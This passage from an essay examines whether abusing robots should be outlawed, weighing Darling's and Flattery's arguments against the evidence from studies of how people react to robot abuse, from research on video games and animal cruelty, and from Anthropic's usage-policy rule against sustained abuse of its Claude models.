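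The condition about attachment is probably the most useful to a lawmaker, because it doesn't require proof of spillover. Suppose a nursing home owns a Paro robot seal and one patient is devoted to it. Property law protects the home's investment, but it doesn't stop the manager from tearing the seal apart in front of her. Coeckelbergh's reason applies to the manager as well, because it rests on the patient's feelings. However, it doesn't protect a robot that nobody cares about. It is also hard to limit, since a teenager may be just as attached to the family car, and the law doesn't stop her parents from scrapping it.

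In 2010 Coeckelbergh suspected that moral consideration should not be based only on human well-being. Flattery replies that if robots feel nothing, they have no well-being to base it on.

### From bad character to a law

Even if people ought not to abuse robots, the law need not forbid it. Flattery himself points out that if the law banned everything that makes people more likely to mistreat others, it would have to ban a third drink and perhaps stressful jobs such as police work. He answers that some robots are more worrying than others, and that it is hard to decide how far the law should enforce many moral principles. Both points are true, but they don't give Darling the premise she needs to get from a moral duty to a law. Most legislatures allow drinking and punish the assaults that drunk people commit, even though they know far more about the effects of alcohol than about the effects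 of robot abuse.

At Darling's 2013 talk, Tim Davies objected that law deals with consequences. This counts more against Sparrow's argument than against the spillover argument that Flattery defends, which does predict harm to people. The law often forbids conduct because it is risky. Drunk driving is an offence even when the driver hits nobody, but its danger is large and well established, which nobody can yet say of robot abuse. If cruelty to robots is a vice with no further effects, a legislator who thinks the state should restrict people only to prevent harm to others has no reason to ban it. Sparrow claims only that there is reason to criticise it.

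Zuckerman reports two other exchanges from the talk that show how different judging someone's character can be from making a case for a law. Darling said a woman had once told her she would have no problem torturing a robot, and had asked whether this made her a bad person. Darling's answer was yes. Then Chris Peterson, an audience member, said he had spent most of his teenage years blowing up Furbies, which are furry talking toys, in the woods. Darling, whose staff portrait showed her holding a flayed Furby, excused him, saying that Furbies are annoying.

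She was presumably joking, but it is hard to see what a law should have done about him. A boy who blows up a dog in the woods harms the dog terribly whether or not anyone sees it, so a law against animal cruelty has good reason to apply in private. A law against robot abuse lacks that reason if the robot cannot suffer. According to Flattery, the legal scholar Kamil Mamak is concerned with public violence towards robots and the discomfort it causes, and he writes that private violence "should not be banned".

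A law limited in this way would still cover the man who hits his robot dinosaur with a hammer in front of small children. But it would look more like a rule about public behaviour than a rule against cruelty, and it would be hard to confine to robots. Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project asked Darling whether people would worry as much about the torture of stuffed animals. She cited Turkle's evidence that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots. That may well be true, but toddlers could still be badly upset by seeing a man tear the head off a teddy bear.

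The wording of such a law would also affect how judges apply it. In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) point out that lawyers, not roboticists, will usually write the laws on robots, so the metaphors roboticists give them will affect what they write. One such metaphor is that robots are "just like people", which *Robot Law* warns against as the "android fallacy". Darling's comparison of robots with animals avoids this metaphor, the one that worries Smart and Richards most, but carries a similar risk. A statute against "cruelty to robots" would make the robot sound like the victim, so a judge deciding whether a factory reset counts as cruelty might consider what is bad for the robot. If the statute referred to distress to onlookers, the judge would have to consider the effect on them instead.

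### The charge of distraction

Some critics think the whole discussion is a mistake. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, call debates in robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best, too remote from what happens to real people. In a later paper with Frank Pasquale, they argue that talk of robot rights shields the makers of AI. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) finds a similar pattern across AI ethics. When scholars give speculative future machines at least as much attention as the documented harms of existing algorithms, those harms come to seem less urgent. The paper attributes this to how the field works, not to anyone's intentions.

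Much of this does not apply to a proposal that gives robots no rights. A manufacturer cannot shift blame on to Pleo if Pleo remains property. Darling also writes about toys and therapy robots already in use, not future machines. The complaint about attention does apply to her, because a legislature that spends time on robot abuse has less time for people harmed by unfair algorithms. But the same is true of any minor law, so the question is whether robot abuse does enough harm to be worth the time. Darling's more recent concern, that companies exploit users' attachment to their products, is plainly about human welfare.

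### A choice of values

Pasquale returned to the subject in November 2026. Naaman and Pasquale think that concern about AI consciousness is really a fight over moral and legal protection. If an AI can suffer, hurting it looks like cruelty, and switching it off might look like murder. They want society to make "a normative choice" to refuse to treat AI as conscious, in order to preserve human rights and dignity. They fear that giving AI rights would harm people. If the law protected AI speech, for example, programs that can write 24 hours a day could drown out human speech.

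Darling could accept nearly all of this. She agrees that robots feel nothing, and a ban on torturing Pleo in the park would not give the robot freedom of speech or stop its owner from switching it off. If a society may refuse to protect AI in order to preserve human dignity, then by the same reasoning it may protect some robots for the sake of children.

Their fear that protection will lead to rights is harder to dismiss, even though the path they describe begins with a finding that AI is conscious and Darling's argument does not. The animal activists in her history turned to the argument about cruelty's effects on people only after they had failed to win protection for the animals' own sake. Someone who believes that AI can suffer but cannot persuade a legislature of it could use Darling's argument in the same way.

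## Does abusing robots make people crueller, and do people want it forbidden?

Darling's forecast depends on many people being upset by robot abuse and wanting a rule against it, while her Kantian argument depends on robot abuse making people crueller. Evidence for one of these three claims is not evidence for the others. Someone can be upset by a video of robot abuse and still think a law against it absurd, and a habit of abusing robots could make a person callous even if it upsets nobody.

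### How people react to robot abuse

The best-known evidence that robot abuse upsets people comes from Darling's workshop in Geneva. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports that participants played with Pleo dinosaurs for an hour before Darling gave them knives and hatchets and told them to attack the toys. They refused, even when she said they could save their own dinosaur by killing someone else's. Then she said all the dinosaurs would be slaughtered unless someone killed one. A man reluctantly stepped forward and struck a Pleo with his hatchet, and the room fell silent for a few seconds.

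This is better treated as an anecdote than as an experiment, which is what the magazine calls it, because there was no comparison group and the participants had several reasons to hold back. The toys were expensive, some were in other people's care, and everyone was watching. People might also hesitate to destroy a vase with a hatchet after spending an hour painting it.

In 2015 Darling ran an experiment with Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal of MIT. They asked people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a cheap, insect-sized toy, with a mallet, and measured how long each person hesitated. They varied whether the toy moved in a lifelike way and whether it came with a story about its character. People who scored high on empathic concern, a standard measure of sympathy for others, hesitated more, and the link was stronger when the toy had a story. This is early work with one simple toy, but it suggests that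 how people treat a robot reveals something about them, which lends some support to Darling's idea that robot abuse could be a warning sign. It doesn't show that hitting the toy made anyone less empathetic.

Reluctance to hurt a robot can also be easy to overcome. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter tells participants to give a stranger what they believe are increasingly severe electric shocks. Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu published a repeat of the experiment in 2008, with a robot in the stranger's place. Every participant gave the highest voltage, compared with about two-thirds in the best-known version of Milgram's experiment.

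Two papers by Fan Yang and others describe a larger recent study. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* appeared in October 2025, and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed in January with an analysis of participants' moral outlooks. Both report 201 participants with the same average age and the same numbers of men and women, so they appear to describe a single sample, and the second does not replicate the first.

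The researchers recruited the participants online and randomly assigned each of them to watch one of three videos of robot abuse, each about 35 seconds long. Participants then rated their emotions. While they watched, software used their webcams to count brief angry expressions on their faces. The averages were as follows:

| Robot | What people did to it | Reported anger | Reported guilt | Brief angry expressions |
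|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged | Broke its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | Kicked and pushed it so that it kept falling | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Struck, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported clearly more anger about the two-legged robot and the humanoid than about the six-legged one. The result for guilt is weaker. The 2025 paper reports that both more humanlike robots provoked significantly more guilt, but in its pairwise comparisons only the result for the two-legged robot meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

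The facial results are harder to interpret. The paper connects them with the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost-human things unsettle people, because viewers also found the two-legged robot the most spine-tingling. But people who watched the humanoid said they were about as angry as those who watched the two-legged robot, and their faces hardly showed it. Even for the two-legged robot, the software found fewer than one brief angry expression for every two viewers.

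A more basic problem is that each robot was abused in a different way. Viewers may have been angrier about the two-legged robot because it had legs like theirs, or because kicking something until it falls looks more like bullying than dismantling it does. The second paper describes the abuse differently, with people laughing at, kicking and pushing both of the more humanlike robots. No one watched a video of a robot being treated gently, so the study compares kinds of abuse but cannot measure how much anger abuse adds.

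Yang's participants watched a short clip of the six-legged robot losing its legs one at a time, like the minesweeper that upset the colonel. Some were mainly curious about how many legs it could lose and still move. Others felt bad for it and called their own reaction irrational. Evidently not everyone reacts as the colonel did, though he was watching the real machine.

### Does the behaviour spill over?

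Many people believe that abusing robots makes people crueller. Yang and colleagues quote one participant who asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" and another who thought that a person who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too. These answers show that the Kantian argument appeals to people who have probably never read Kant, but they are not evidence that it is true.

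Darling and Flattery acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown whether abusing robots desensitises people. The closest experiments test something slightly different.

In a 2021 study of voice assistants, a team led by Alexis Hiniker at the University of Washington had 22 children aged five to ten talk to an on-screen character that sometimes slowed its speech. The children learned to say "bungo" to speed it up. Most of them later tried the word on a parent who spoke slowly, often as a joke, but few used it with a researcher who did the same. This suggests that a habit learned from a machine can carry over to people, at least for a short time, but that even young children adjust it to the person they are talking to. Saying "bungo" is not cruel, though, and cruel habits might not carry over in the same way.

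Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill reported a different danger. In their studies, people who saw machines as having social and emotional abilities came to see other people as less human and became more willing to accept mistreating them. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for Darling's case, because a law that encouraged people to see robots as victims might also encourage them to see robots as more like humans. It would support Bryson's view that robots should look and act like tools. But the studies didn't test a ban on robot abuse, so they don't show that such a law would have this effect.

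Researchers have also studied rudeness to chatbots, though mostly to find out whether it produces better answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes two studies with conflicting results. Ziqi Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that impolite wording often made answers worse. Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found in 2025 that ChatGPT-4o got 84.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions right with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the politest. Neither result is evidence about how users later treat people, but that question matters more if rudeness sometimes works, because users then have a reason to be rude.

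### Video games and animal cruelty

Because there is little direct evidence, writers on both sides rely on comparisons. Regev uses the two most common ones in his essay on chatbots. The essay opens with BadClaude, a program that lets a user crack an animated whip across Claude's window. Each crack interrupts the chatbot and orders it to work faster. Regev laughed at a video of it, then was disturbed, out of concern for people rather than the chatbot.

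Violent video games are the obvious reason to doubt Kant. Players have killed enormous numbers of lifelike characters, and Regev accepts that decades of research did not confirm the fear that this would turn them into killers. He cites the American Psychological Association, which concluded in 2020 that there was not enough evidence to link violent games causally to violent behaviour. It also reaffirmed a small but reliable link between such games and milder aggression, such as yelling and pushing. This less often quoted finding leaves some room for spillover, though the effect would be much smaller than Kant's words suggest.

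Regev answers that players have no relationship with the characters they shoot, whereas people have a rapport with AI. They ask it to draft apologies and prepare them for job interviews, and they confess things to it. He thinks that rapport makes cruelty worse. This hypothesis is plausible, but he doesn't cite an experiment that tests it. It also fits an owner who torments a robot pet she has lived with for a year better than it fits a teenager who kicks a delivery robot he has never seen.

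Regev mentions the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, who impaled a dog's head on a stake years before he first killed a man, but says the first act did not directly cause the second. He also notes that the FBI began tracking animal cruelty in 2016. That decision shows that police find the information useful, but it could be useful even if cruelty to animals only accompanies violence and does not cause it.

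In a well-known 1999 study, the sociologist Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with those of 153 neighbours. The animal abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime. But they were also more likely to have committed property and drug offences, and the animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. If cruelty to animals led people to be cruel to humans, it should usually come first. The study fits better with the idea that some people break many kinds of rules.

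This supports Darling's suggestion that abuse could be a warning sign more than it supports Kant's view. Even her suggestion needs separate evidence for robots, because someone who hurts a dog ignores or enjoys its pain, but someone who smashes a toy may correctly believe that it feels none.

Video games are probably the better guide to spillover, because game characters also feel nothing and researchers have run experiments on players. That research gives little reason to expect that robot abuse causes serious violence. But robots have bodies, and hitting one uses the same movements as hitting a person, so it would not be very surprising if robot abuse had a somewhat larger effect than games.

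### Do people want a rule?

Most of the Geneva participants called the idea of legislation ridiculous, even though they had been upset. Yang's participants were more divided when asked, in an open question, whether society should have rules or laws to protect robots. The researchers grouped the answers by the robot each person had seen and by a "progressivism" score. This score doesn't measure party politics, but how much more weight people give to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity.

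Among the 70 people who saw the six-legged robot, most high scorers and most low scorers opposed special protection, usually saying that property law was enough. Of the 68 low scorers who saw one of the more humanlike robots, about 40% favoured some protection and 60% opposed it. Some of the supporters wanted robots to have the same protection from mistreatment as animals. The 63 high scorers who saw those robots were often open to protection if robots met a condition, such as becoming sentient or joining households as family members.

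The 40% figure is the closest thing here to support for Darling's forecast, but it represents only about 27 people. They answered shortly after watching someone abuse a robot, when sympathy was presumably high. They were asked an open question about "rules or laws", not whether they would accept a fine or a limit on what they do with their own property. The conditional answers do not support Darling's proposal to protect robots such as Pleo now, because people who would protect robots once they can feel want a law for the robots' sake.

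Legislatures have shown little sign of adopting the protections Darling argues for. BBC News reported in 2007 that South Korea was drawing up an ethical code to prevent people from abusing robots, and robots from abusing people, but an ethical code is not a criminal statute. No legislature seems to have passed a general law against robot abuse that binds owners as animal cruelty law does.

The Idaho and Utah laws against AI personhood do not regulate how people treat robots. Idaho's statute bars personhood for AI, as well as for inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and other things, including plants, land, bodies of water and the weather.

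### Anthropic's rule against abusing its models

The nearest thing to a ban on abuse is a company's policy. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new terms, partly "to address abusive behavior toward our models". Since 12 November, the company's *Usage Policy* has forbidden users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in a section that also forbids bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty. The clause applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including businesses that build on Claude and their customers.

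CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, model testing and dark themes in creative writing. If insults do improve a chatbot's accuracy, a user who repeatedly insults it for that reason has a purpose and might not be breaking the rule.

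Enforcement is also mild. According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, the main response will be for Claude to end the conversation, which it can already do. EconoTimes notes that the user can then start a new one. The clause does not mention banning users, although the wider policy lets Anthropic warn them or limit, suspend or terminate their access.

The clause doesn't include a reason, but Anthropic's earlier statements suggest one. The company first let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025. In *Claude ended the conversation*, the blogger thehumanaidetector quotes the announcement, which describes this as one of several low-resource ways to reduce risks to the models' welfare, in case they can have any. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says that if Claude experiences something like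 discomfort, "these experiences matter to us".

If that is also the reason for the new rule, Anthropic is protecting the model in case someone can wrong it, whereas Darling would protect robots even though she is sure nobody can wrong them. The method of enforcement fits this reading, because ending a conversation spares the model whatever the user would have typed next but does little for the user's character if he can open a new chat and carry on. The exemption for cruelty with a purpose doesn't show whether the rule is for the model's sake or the user's, because animal cruelty laws also commonly permit some suffering that serves a purpose.

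The rule is a term in a software contract rather than a law against robot abuse, and a user who dislikes it can go to another company. It covers anyone who sends inputs to Claude, so it would presumably apply to someone who spent weeks taunting a talking toy dinosaur that ran on the model. It would probably not apply if he silently hit the toy with a hammer.
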